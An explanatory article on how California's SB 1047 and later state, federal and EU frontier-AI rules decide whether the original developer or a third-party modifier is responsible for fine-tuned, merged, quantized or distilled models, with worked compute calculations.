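# How frontier AI bills after California's SB 1047 treat models modified by third parties

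## What SB 1047 required of original developers when others modified a model

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws for the companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the US Congress have worked on several since 2024. The bills aim to prevent rare but very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build, and they put most of their duties on the company that trained the model. But other people usually change the model afterward by retraining it, removing its safeguards or building it into products, so legislators have to decide who is responsible for the result. Here, "original developer" means the company that trained the model, "modifier" means an unaffiliated person or company that changes it, and "modified model" means any version made from an existing model.

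California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have made the original developer of a model responsible for most modified versions as well as for the original. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The Assembly passed it on August 28 and the Senate on August 29, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### What a modifier can do to a model

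A trained model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model outputs. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on new data, which changes the weights slightly. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes so that it writes better summaries. Someone else might fine-tune the same model on examples of compliance with dangerous requests until it stops refusing them. Either job usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) used in the original training.

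Some changes need no training. A modifier can merge models by combining the weights of two or more versions into one model, for instance by averaging them. A modifier can also quantize a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, so that it loses some accuracy but can run on cheaper machines. Another option is to leave the weights alone and add software around them, such as a search engine or a tool that executes code. Distillation, by contrast, requires training. The modifier collects an existing model's answers and trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate them. The new model need not contain any of the original weights, but it may still reproduce much of the original's ability.

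How much control the original developer has over modifications depends on how it gives people access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it on their own machines. The original developer does not see the change and cannot refuse it or take the file back. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights on its own computers and trains the model on data customers send in, so it can screen the data, test the customized model or close the account. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, describes a similar trade-off, in which outsiders can inspect open tools but also easily alter them, while closed tools are harder to misuse but escape independent scrutiny.

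### The final rule

The wording that both houses approved stands in the enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It applied to a "covered model", which meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It then attached to each covered model a family of "covered model derivatives", of four kinds:

- an unmodified copy of the covered model;
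- a copy with changes after training that had nothing to do with fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, and spent more than $10 million doing so, created a new covered model and became its developer, with all of a developer's duties. A modifier who did not meet both thresholds was not a developer and had no duties under the act, although other laws still applied. Smaller contributions by different people were not added together. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a public summary of the last major round of changes, that a modifier had to spend the whole threshold amount itself before it had any obligations. He expected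 common-law standards to deal with people who split a fine-tuning run among themselves to stay under the threshold.

Most of the techniques described above fit this scheme fairly easily. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Averaging two sets of weights uses no new training data, and neither does the simplest form of quantizing, so both would most naturally count as changes unrelated to fine-tuning, which had no compute limit. Connecting a model to tools also made a derivative. Distillation fits less well, because a model trained from scratch on another's outputs is hard to describe as a "copy". On a plain reading, such a model was not a derivative, and nobody had duties for it as a model in its own right unless it passed the 10^26 and $100 million tests itself.

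Read literally, the fine-tuning clause also left out cheaper fine-tunes, which met neither the definition of a new covered model nor that of a fine-tuned derivative. The $10 million condition appears in both. In the first, it makes it harder to qualify as a developer. In the second, it limited the definition to copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. How much this would have excluded depends on the price of computing. In the spring of 2024, one rough public estimate put 10^26 operations at about $70 million, and at that price $10 million buys roughly 1.4×10^25 operations. The clause would then have covered fine-tunes between that figure and 3×10^25 operations, but not the far smaller ones that worried people most.

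This looks like a drafting mistake. The June version of the clause had no price condition, and Calvin presented the $10 million figure as protection for small modifiers, without suggesting that it also released original developers. A court would have had grounds to close the gap, because the act ended with an instruction to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and the duty to test for "post-training modifications" covered fine-tuning of any size. The Legislature probably meant the original developer to remain responsible for every fine-tune below the $10 million threshold, and both supporters and opponents argued about the bill on that understanding.

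### The duty of reasonable care

SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care to avoid a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

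Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, a document setting out how it would manage these risks. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model and its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. It also had to describe in detail how the tests dealt with later modification and with the possible use of the model to create another covered model. Before release, the developer had to assess what the model could do and take reasonable care to put in safeguards to keep the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer could not release the model if either the model or its derivatives still posed an unreasonable risk.

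Several other duties applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer". The developer had to protect those against theft and unsafe modification, report safety incidents affecting them within 72 hours, and be able to shut them down. The bill did not define "controlled", but the clearest example would be a custom version on the company's own fine-tuning service. None of these duties applied to a copy someone else had downloaded to their own computer. The original developer therefore had to consider before release what anyone might do to the model, but afterwards had to manage only the versions it still controlled.

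Suppose a company trains a covered model and publishes the weights. A small group then spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals and uses the result in an attack that does $600 million of damage to a power grid. On the intended reading, the group is not a developer under the act, though its members may well have committed crimes under other laws. The case against the company depends on whether, before release, it tested how the model behaved after this sort of fine-tuning and acted sensibly on the results. If a firm had instead spent $25 million and used 3.5×10^25 operations to fine-tune the model, that firm would have been the developer of a new covered model and would have had those duties itself.

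Even a careless developer would not have been responsible for every such attack. The bill covered only harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled, and it excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. He argued that ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, would not hold the original developer responsible in that case, and the amended bill followed tort law.

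In judging reasonable care, a court was to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The Attorney General could sue for damages and, where a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations. The 10 percent cap comes to about $10 million for the cheapest covered model. The bill also voided any contract term that shifted this liability to others in exchange for access to the developer's products, so a licence could not make modifiers bear the original developer's liability under the act.

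### How the line moved in 2024

The early drafts went much further. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 20 version, describes a bill built on "hazardous capabilities", meaning abilities that would make mass-casualty weapons or comparable harms significantly easier to bring about. A model had such a capability even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability had to put safeguards in place before release against the misuse of derivative models and the creation of dangerous ones, and impose reasonable requirements on the people who made derivatives.

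The April 8 text of SB 1047 defined "derivative model" broadly, as any modified or unmodified copy of a model or any combination of a model with other software. The only exception was a model trained entirely independently. The definition set no upper limit on fine-tuning, so even if a modifier had spent more on retraining than the original developer had spent on training, the result would still have counted as the original developer's derivative. The clause on outside experts covered only changes made by experts "intending to demonstrate those abilities", so it worked as a testing standard that required developers to judge a model by what skilled people could deliberately get it to do.

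The Legislature amended the bill again on April 16, April 30 and May 16, but when the Assembly took it up, it still had no limit on how much fine-tuning a derivative model could undergo. Under the June 5 text, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the threshold was 2.5×10^25. Developers also had to give modifiers enough information to calculate the threshold for a given model.

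Two weeks later the Assembly committee proposed replacing the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations, which stayed in the bill. The two rules set similar thresholds for the smallest covered model, but the difference grows for larger models. If the original was trained with 10^27 operations, a modifier would have needed 2.5×10^26 operations to take over responsibility under the percentage rule, but 3×10^25, or 3 percent of the original, under the fixed rule. A state body could have adjusted the fixed threshold from 2027.

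The same amendments closed a loophole for original developers. Earlier drafts had exempted derivative models from most of the bill without requiring that a derivative belong to someone else, so a developer could have copied its own model onto different hardware and claimed the exemption for the copy. To prevent this, the committee rewrote the duties to cover "covered models and covered model derivatives." It also dropped the concept of hazardous capability, and with it the clause about outside experts. In the final bill, the requirement to test for post-training modifications served the same purpose as that clause.

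The August amendments, which Calvin summarized, added the $10 million floor and the limit on causation. They also changed the standard of care. Earlier versions had required "reasonable assurance" that models and derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk, which critics read as close to a guarantee. The final bill required "reasonable care", which Calvin explained as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The definition of a derivative did not change between the August 22 text and the enrolled bill.

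| Version | When a fine-tuned model stopped being the original developer's responsibility | Standard for the original developer |
|---|---|---|
| April 8, 2024 | Never; only an independently trained model fell outside | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards |
| June 5, 2024 | Fine-tuning above 25 percent of the original training compute | Reasonable assurance |
| Committee amendments, June 18, 2024 | Fine-tuning at 3×10^25 operations or more | Reasonable assurance |
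| Enrolled bill, passed August 28–29, 2024 | Fine-tuning at 3×10^25 operations or more and costing over $10 million | Reasonable care |

### The argument over the rule

The case for the rule rests on how easily safeguards can be removed. If a modifier can cheaply remove a model's refusals, testing only the unmodified model gives the public very little evidence of what the release will lead to, and a developer can pass every test while publishing something dangerous. The blogger thezvi made a similar argument in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, when the 25 percent rule appeared. He welcomed the rule as a fix for the April text, which could have made anyone who released open weights liable for future models with little connection to theirs. He thought the division was fair because below the threshold the original developer had done most of the work. But he rejected the view that any fine-tuning at all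 should end the original developer's responsibility. Because safety measures on open models are easy to remove, he thought this view was very close to asking for no rules on open models. Holding the original developer responsible is also practical, because one identifiable company makes the irreversible decision to publish the weights, whereas later modifiers may be anonymous, abroad or without money.

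The case against holding original developers responsible is that they cannot foresee what strangers will do with a model, let alone prevent it. The California Chamber of Commerce made this objection in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. It argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, and that developers would find it harder to release open models if they had to answer for uses beyond their control. The committee supported the bill but doubted that developers could meet one of its demands. The fine-tuning threshold made the original developer guarantee that a model would stay safe even if someone retrained it with almost a third of the original compute, and the committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". For comparison, it cited leaked specifications, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that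 OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI's guidance indicated that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data, while the bill's threshold was almost a third of the original compute.

The committee's numbers support both sides. They show that a developer could test only a tiny fraction of the modifications it would be responsible for, but also that the modifications most worth testing are very cheap. A threshold low enough to make the modifier responsible for those would have left the original developer responsible for almost nothing. The change to reasonable care made the word "guarantee" much less apt, since the developer no longer had to promise that no fine-tune would ever turn out badly. But the new standard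 did not specify what a company should do when its tests showed that a hundred examples were enough to defeat its safeguards. For a hosted model, the sensible response might be to screen customers' data. For an open-weight model with dangerous underlying abilities, it might be to withhold the weights, which the bill's critics feared and some of its supporters wanted. Much of the disagreement over the derivative rule was about whether the state should ever be able to demand that.

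### The veto and the bills that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to the law firm Foley (2024), he highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered. That objection doesn't settle whether the original developer of a covered model is responsible for what others make of it, and a law that covered different models would still have to address that question.

Five later measures address the subject: California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, which passed the state legislature in June 2025 and was amended in March 2026; Illinois' SB 315; a federal draft of June 2026 called the Great American AI Act; and the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, of July 2026. These bills keep SB 1047's figure of 10^26 operations, now to define a "frontier model", and they regulate the "frontier developer", the person who trained or began to train such a model. Some duties apply only to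 a "large" frontier developer, which must also meet a size test that varies by bill.

The later bills rely on transparency, and in that respect they are closer to SB 1047 than the fight over it might suggest. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, describes transparency as the main thing the bill would have added to existing law, because developers would have had to publish their safety protocols as well as follow them. Under SB 1047, however, the published protocol would also have had to address derivative models, and developers would have had a duty of care that covered those models.

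## Deciding whether a modifier becomes a regulated developer

SB 1047 set a fine-tuning threshold above which a modifier became a developer. The state laws that followed have no such threshold. They regulate "frontier developers" of "frontier models", and a modifier has duties only if it and its model meet those definitions. New York later adopted California's wording of the definitions and Illinois adopted a close variant, so an ambiguity in the California text now matters in three states.

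### The two definitions in SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as a general-purpose model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its attempts at tasks) and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

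A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" at least enough computing power to meet the threshold. Because intended use counts, the act covers a company when it starts a large training run, before the total has reached 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a large one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

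A company that does all the training itself adds up the operations from each stage. Suppose it trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and then uses another 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the model is a frontier model and the company is a frontier developer. Without the words about later training, the company could have argued that neither stage exceeded the threshold.

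The phrase "the developer applies" seems to protect original developers as well. Suppose a company stops at 9×10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a third party then trains the model further. The company did not apply that extra training, so it should not become a frontier developer because of it.

### Whose computing power counts

SB 53 can be read in two ways when one company modifies a model that another trained. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and a hospital group fine-tunes the model with 10^21 operations. On an own-compute reading, the hospital group counts only its 10^21 operations and falls far below the threshold. On an inherited-compute reading, it also counts the original 3×10^26 operations, so any fine-tuning at all makes it a frontier developer.

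A reader argued for inherited compute in a comment under *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post published as the bill approached its final votes. The reader pointed to the clause that counts the original training run and asked why someone who fine-tunes an existing model could leave that run out. The definition of a frontier model supports the reader on this point. It counts the original run without any condition on who carried it out, and the words "preceding foundation model" imply that a modified model is a new model built from an earlier one. The hospital group's version is therefore probably a frontier model.

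The hospital group is still not necessarily a frontier developer, because that definition has its own condition about how much computing power the person has used or intends to use. The hospital group has used 10^21 operations. It benefits from the earlier 3×10^26, but in ordinary English it used the model, and the original developer used the computing power. If compute were inherited, the condition would add very little. Every finished frontier model took more than 10^26 operations to train, so anyone who had trained one would meet the condition automatically. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make words redundant. The condition also covers companies whose large run is still under way, but that explains only "intends to use", and "has used" would still be redundant if compute were inherited.

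The condition requires the person to have used the computing that counts toward the total. The best textual argument against this reading is that the condition refers back to the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, which include the original training run. But those specifications describe which kinds of computing count.

The act's purpose also supports the own-compute reading. In its findings, the Legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems while avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. If modifiers inherited the original model's compute, a hobbyist who fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model and posted the result would be a frontier developer with publication and reporting duties. SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider how easily people can tell,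 before they start training, whether the act will apply to them. Many companies do not disclose how much compute they used, so modifiers who had to count it would often have no way of knowing whether they were covered. The own-compute reading is the better one, though the act's wording leaves some doubt.

New York now has the same wording as California, and descriptions of it by law firms and policy groups do not quite settle whether a modifier becomes a regulated developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) says that the compute count in both states is cumulative and includes fine-tuning and other modifications. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the New York act similarly. Both are accurate about which models qualify, but the doubt is about who counts as a developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's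 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) comes closer to the reading that counts only a modifier's own compute. It advises an organization to check whether "its current training" exceeds or is meant to exceed 10^26 operations, and it treats companies that only license, host or build applications on other people's models as outside the act. However, its list of exempt activities does not include fine-tuning. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) is more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or materially modify frontier models to assess whether this brings them within the law.

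Some cases remain awkward even if a modifier does not inherit the original developer's compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7×10^25 operations, and an unaffiliated company trains it with another 4×10^25. The total is 1.1×10^26, and as Cooley notes, later training can push a model over the threshold when the original run fell short. The result would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer because neither used 10^26 operations itself. To close this gap, a court would have to count the first company's compute toward the second's total, and it would then need a reason not to do the same to the hospital group.

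Companies could also deliberately split a training run between them. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue for its size test but has no similar rule for their computing power. Its codified definitions, as Counsel Stack sets them out, also do not define "person". New York and Illinois define a person to include a group "acting in concert", so two firms that agreed to split a training run could count as one person.

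Another problem arises when a company that is already a frontier developer because of its own models fine-tunes a competitor's open-weight model and releases the result. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", but doesn't specify that the developer must have trained the original. Read literally, this provision would require the company to publish a report on a modification that the hospital group could release without one.

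### Large companies that customize someone else's model

If modifiers count only their own compute, SB 53 leaves out many companies that could afford to comply. Before the bill became law, *More on SB 53* pointed out that a company with more than $500 million in revenue could license a base model, customize it as it liked and have no obligations under the act. The post argued that most large companies would do this because frontier models are very expensive to build, and predicted that California would try to regulate these companies too if the practice became common.

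The same post cited an industry count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. It used the figure to criticize a size test based on a company's total revenue, but how many of these companies the act covers also depends on the definition of a frontier developer. If a company inherits the compute used to train the model it modifies, any of them would become a large frontier developer by fine-tuning a single frontier model. If only a company's own compute counts, the act applies to the few that can afford a run of 10^26 operations.

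The exemption is sensible for most companies that customize models. A bank that trains a model to follow its complaints procedure has not made a biological weapons attack more likely, and it has little to add to the original developer's assessment. But the exemption depends on how much compute a company uses, not on what it changes, so it also covers a company that fine-tunes a frontier model on virology data or trains away its refusals.

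There is good evidence that the Legislature meant to confine the act to companies that train at the frontier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, describes the bill's main targets as developers that "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power" and earn more than $500 million a year. It also lists changes made to satisfy opponents, which raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

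The evidence that legislators wanted to exempt large customizers is weaker. These companies don't appear in the act's findings or the committee's list of changes. SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification, so the Legislature knew that outsiders would modify frontier models. It also wrote in the findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might eventually need further legislation. Large companies modifying someone else's frontier model fit neither description. Their exemption looks like a consequence of how the Legislature defined developers, and probably not something it debated separately.

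In its first annual review, due by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology could recommend a change, but the Legislature would have to amend the act. New York could act more quickly because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the state's act and could explain how modifiers should count their compute.

### New York's distillation test

New York began with different definitions. The bill that passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model made by "knowledge distillation" from a model of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

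The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the desired answer. The definition addressed the gap that SB 1047 had left for distilled models, but it did not cover a new model as large as the one it learned from. Developers and the state could also have argued over how similar two models' capabilities had to be.

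A person who made such a model did not automatically have duties, because the bill regulated only a "large developer", someone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that made a frontier model by spending $6 million on distillation would not have become a large developer until its 17th project of that size. An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill had put a $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer, and Cooley's description of the original act also places it there.

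The distillation test would therefore have applied mostly to companies that were already large developers. Suppose one of them trained a model with 3×10^26 operations, then used 10^25 operations to distill it into a cheaper version. At the 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, the distilled version would have cost about $7 million and been a frontier model in its own right. A competitor that distilled the same model from its published answers would have been in the same position if it had also spent more than $100 million on frontier training.

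The spending test made the position of ordinary fine-tuners clearer than it is in California. A large developer had to be a person who "has spent" the $100 million, so the original developer's spending would not count toward the total for a hospital group that fine-tuned the model.

Under the June text, the recipient of a frontier model also became the large developer, and took on the duties, if the original developer transferred full intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them. An ordinary open-weight licence would not have had this effect, because the original developer normally keeps its rights in the model. The rule dealt with outright sales, after which the seller may have no say over the model and the buyer may never have trained one.

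Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law before reaching a compromise with the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

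The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the earlier article and adopted California's definitions of frontier model and frontier developer almost word for word. The new definitions no longer include the distillation test or either compute-cost threshold, and they have no rule for transferred rights. A large frontier developer has to renew a disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, but a buyer that has trained nothing does not fit the definition of a frontier developer. The seller, which "has trained" the model, therefore seems to remain the model's only frontier developer under the amended act.

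In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) reports that the planned amendments were meant to bring the act closer to California's. Neither of her stated reasons is about distillation in particular, although a definition based on "similar or equivalent capabilities" was easy to criticize as unspecific. Consistency between states also helps companies that must comply with both laws.

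Eden made a more specific objection in *New York's RAISE Act*, an assessment for the law firm BurgherGray. He described a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write protocols about disasters that cause 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He thought these obligations were out of proportion to the company's resources and the risk of its products, and could deter experimentation. But the start-up would not have been a large developer under the June text, because its total spending was far below $100 million. It also would not have been one under Eden's own account of the act, which gives the size test as $500 million in annual revenue.

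His worry about proportion would have been stronger against a bill that applied the $5 million figure without the larger spending test. As passed, the distillation test threatened few small companies, and its removal mainly benefits large ones. A frontier developer's small distilled models now fall outside the definition of a frontier model unless their own training passes 10^26 operations. One could argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the larger model, so that the larger model's compute counts too. That argument is stronger when the smaller model starts as a cut-down copy of the larger one than when its developer trains it from scratch.

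### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026, and it takes effect on the same date as New York's act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The federal draft called the Great American AI Act also keeps the 10^26 threshold. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses nearly the same definitions as the state laws, but some of the small differences matter to a modifier.

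| Law or bill | Words linking the developer to the compute | Catch-all for later changes | Size test for a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The person "has used, or intends to use" it | "other material modifications" | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| Illinois SB 315, as engrossed | The person trains the model "using computing power that meets" the threshold | "other material modifications" | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
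| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The entity trained the model "using a quantity of computing power that meets" the threshold | "other substantial modification" | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |

Illinois came closest to stating explicitly whether a modifier becomes a regulated developer. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19, added two sentences to the definition of a frontier developer. One excluded a frontier model's original developer when someone unaffiliated had made a modified version of the model. The other included an unaffiliated modifier if it met the definition's requirements "with respect to that modified or derivative version".

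The sentence about original developers was badly drafted because it did not limit the exclusion to the modified version. Read literally, it might have meant that a company stopped being a frontier developer altogether as soon as anyone fine-tuned one of its models, which nobody can have intended. The sentence about modifiers confirmed that a modifier could become a frontier developer but did not explain how to count its compute. Readers still had to rely on the main definition, which is the source of the uncertainty.

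Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that the Senate passed, has the same definitions but omits the two sentences, which do not seem to have returned since. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the enacted definitions as "materially identical" to those in California and New York.

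That description is fair for a company that trains its own models, but less so for a modifier. Illinois dropped California's separate condition about what the person "has used, or intends to use". The engrossed definition covers someone who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the specifications for one, and those specifications include the original run. The natural reading is still that the same person trains the model and uses the computing power. But the strongest argument against counting inherited compute in California depends on the words Illinois dropped, so an Illinois court would have slightly more room to count it.

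The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, and its compute clause also relies on a definition that doesn't fit. Where the states count compute used for "other material modifications", the clause counts compute used for any "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as the release of its weights. Releasing weights uses no training compute, so it adds nothing to the total. The definition also covers only changes to frontier models, while the compute clause covers changes to any earlier foundation model, including one well below the threshold.

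A likely explanation is that the drafters had already defined "material modification" as a significant change to a developer's frontier AI framework, and replaced the word without checking how this would affect the compute count. The effect is limited because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are listed separately and still count, so the defined term mainly affects training that fits neither label. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment, so rules about deployment could change which training a modifier has to count.

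The FRONTIER Act's size test suits modifiers somewhat better than a test of total revenue. It combines revenue with spending on AI development, including fine-tuning and modification. A retailer with billions in sales but a small AI budget would not be a large frontier developer, even if a court did count the original model's training compute toward the retailer's total. The Commerce Department could raise the compute and size thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so Congress would have to act if modifiers below 10^26 operations turned out to be dangerous.

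### Two designs that cover modifiers directly

Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, took a simpler approach in a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025). The draft defines a developer as someone who sets the objectives for training or fine-tuning a model and carries out or directs its training, fine-tuning or release. A person who fine-tunes an existing model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, is also a developer "of that fine-tuned model". The draft has no compute threshold, so no one has to decide whether the original model's compute counts toward the modifier's total.

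Being a developer under this draft brings few duties by itself. A company must publish a framework for catastrophic risk only once it and its affiliates have spent $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months, predominantly on frontier AI. If an AI company above that threshold fine-tuned a competitor's open-weight model, it would have to state whether its framework covered the modified model and explain any exclusion. Neither the hospital group nor a small group that removed a model's safeguards would have this duty.

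The draft does cover small modifiers in one area. Any developer of a language model designed mainly for children, large or small, would have to publish a document describing how the model should behave. A start-up that fine-tuned an open-weight model into a reading tutor for eight-year-olds would be the tutor's developer and would have to comply. Ball's draft thus decides who the developer of a modified model is separately from how much that developer must do, whereas California's definitions decide both at once, at least for the smallest duties.

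The European Commission set a relative compute threshold in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which explain duties under the EU's AI Act. The guidelines treat a modifier as the "provider" (the company with the legal duties) of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The one-third figure is an indicative test of whether a change is significant enough to shift responsibility, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. For most general-purpose models, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, for example the new training data. For a model with "systemic risk", a category that the AI Act presumes to include models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the modifier also takes on the category's heavier duties.

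Like the 25 percent rule in SB 1047's June 2024 text, the European one-third rule sets a threshold that rises with the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^26, the same as under the own-compute reading of SB 53. The European threshold is lower than California's for smaller original models and higher for larger ones.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24. For an original model trained with 3×10^26 operations, this is thirty times lower than the threshold that would apply if the developer had published the figure.

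## Measuring real modifications against the legal thresholds

A modifier who cannot find out how much compute went into a model can often estimate it from two other numbers: how many parameters the model has, and how many tokens its developer trained it on. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

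The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The formula counts only these active parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and a main training run of 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3×10^24 operations. Using all the parameters by mistake would give 9.3×10^25, just short of the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model.

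The formula is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because the model also uses computing power to generate the attempts that are scored during training.

### One model, fine-tuned

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. That takes 1.2×10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model under SB 53. SB 1047 would also have covered it if the compute had cost more than $100 million, which the examples here assume. The company publishes the weights, and an unaffiliated firm fine-tunes all of them on 1 billion tokens, roughly the text of several thousand books. The fine-tuning uses 2.4×10^21 operations, about 1/12,500 of SB 1047's threshold of 3×10^25.

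Under SB 1047, the original developer would have been responsible for the modified model. Under the EU guidelines, the firm does not become a provider, because it used one 50,000th of the original compute and the threshold is one third. Under SB 53, the firm's status depends on whether the original model's training compute counts toward the firm's total. If it doesn't, the firm is about 42,000 times below the threshold and has no duties. If it does, the firm's total is 1.200024×10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer, as training on even a single token would have.

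The firm would have had to train on 12.5 trillion tokens to cross SB 1047's threshold. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, gives the same figure for that model's entire pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Crossing the European one-third threshold would take about 17 trillion tokens, and reaching 10^26 operations in the modification alone would take about 42 trillion. If the original developer had kept its compute secret and the firm could not estimate it, the European threshold would drop to about 1.4 trillion tokens.

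A firm that trained the model on another 20 trillion tokens would use 4.8×10^25 operations. It would be responsible for the modified model under SB 1047 and the European guidelines. If SB 53 counts only the firm's own compute, the firm would not be responsible under that law, even though the modified model would have had 40 percent more training than the original.

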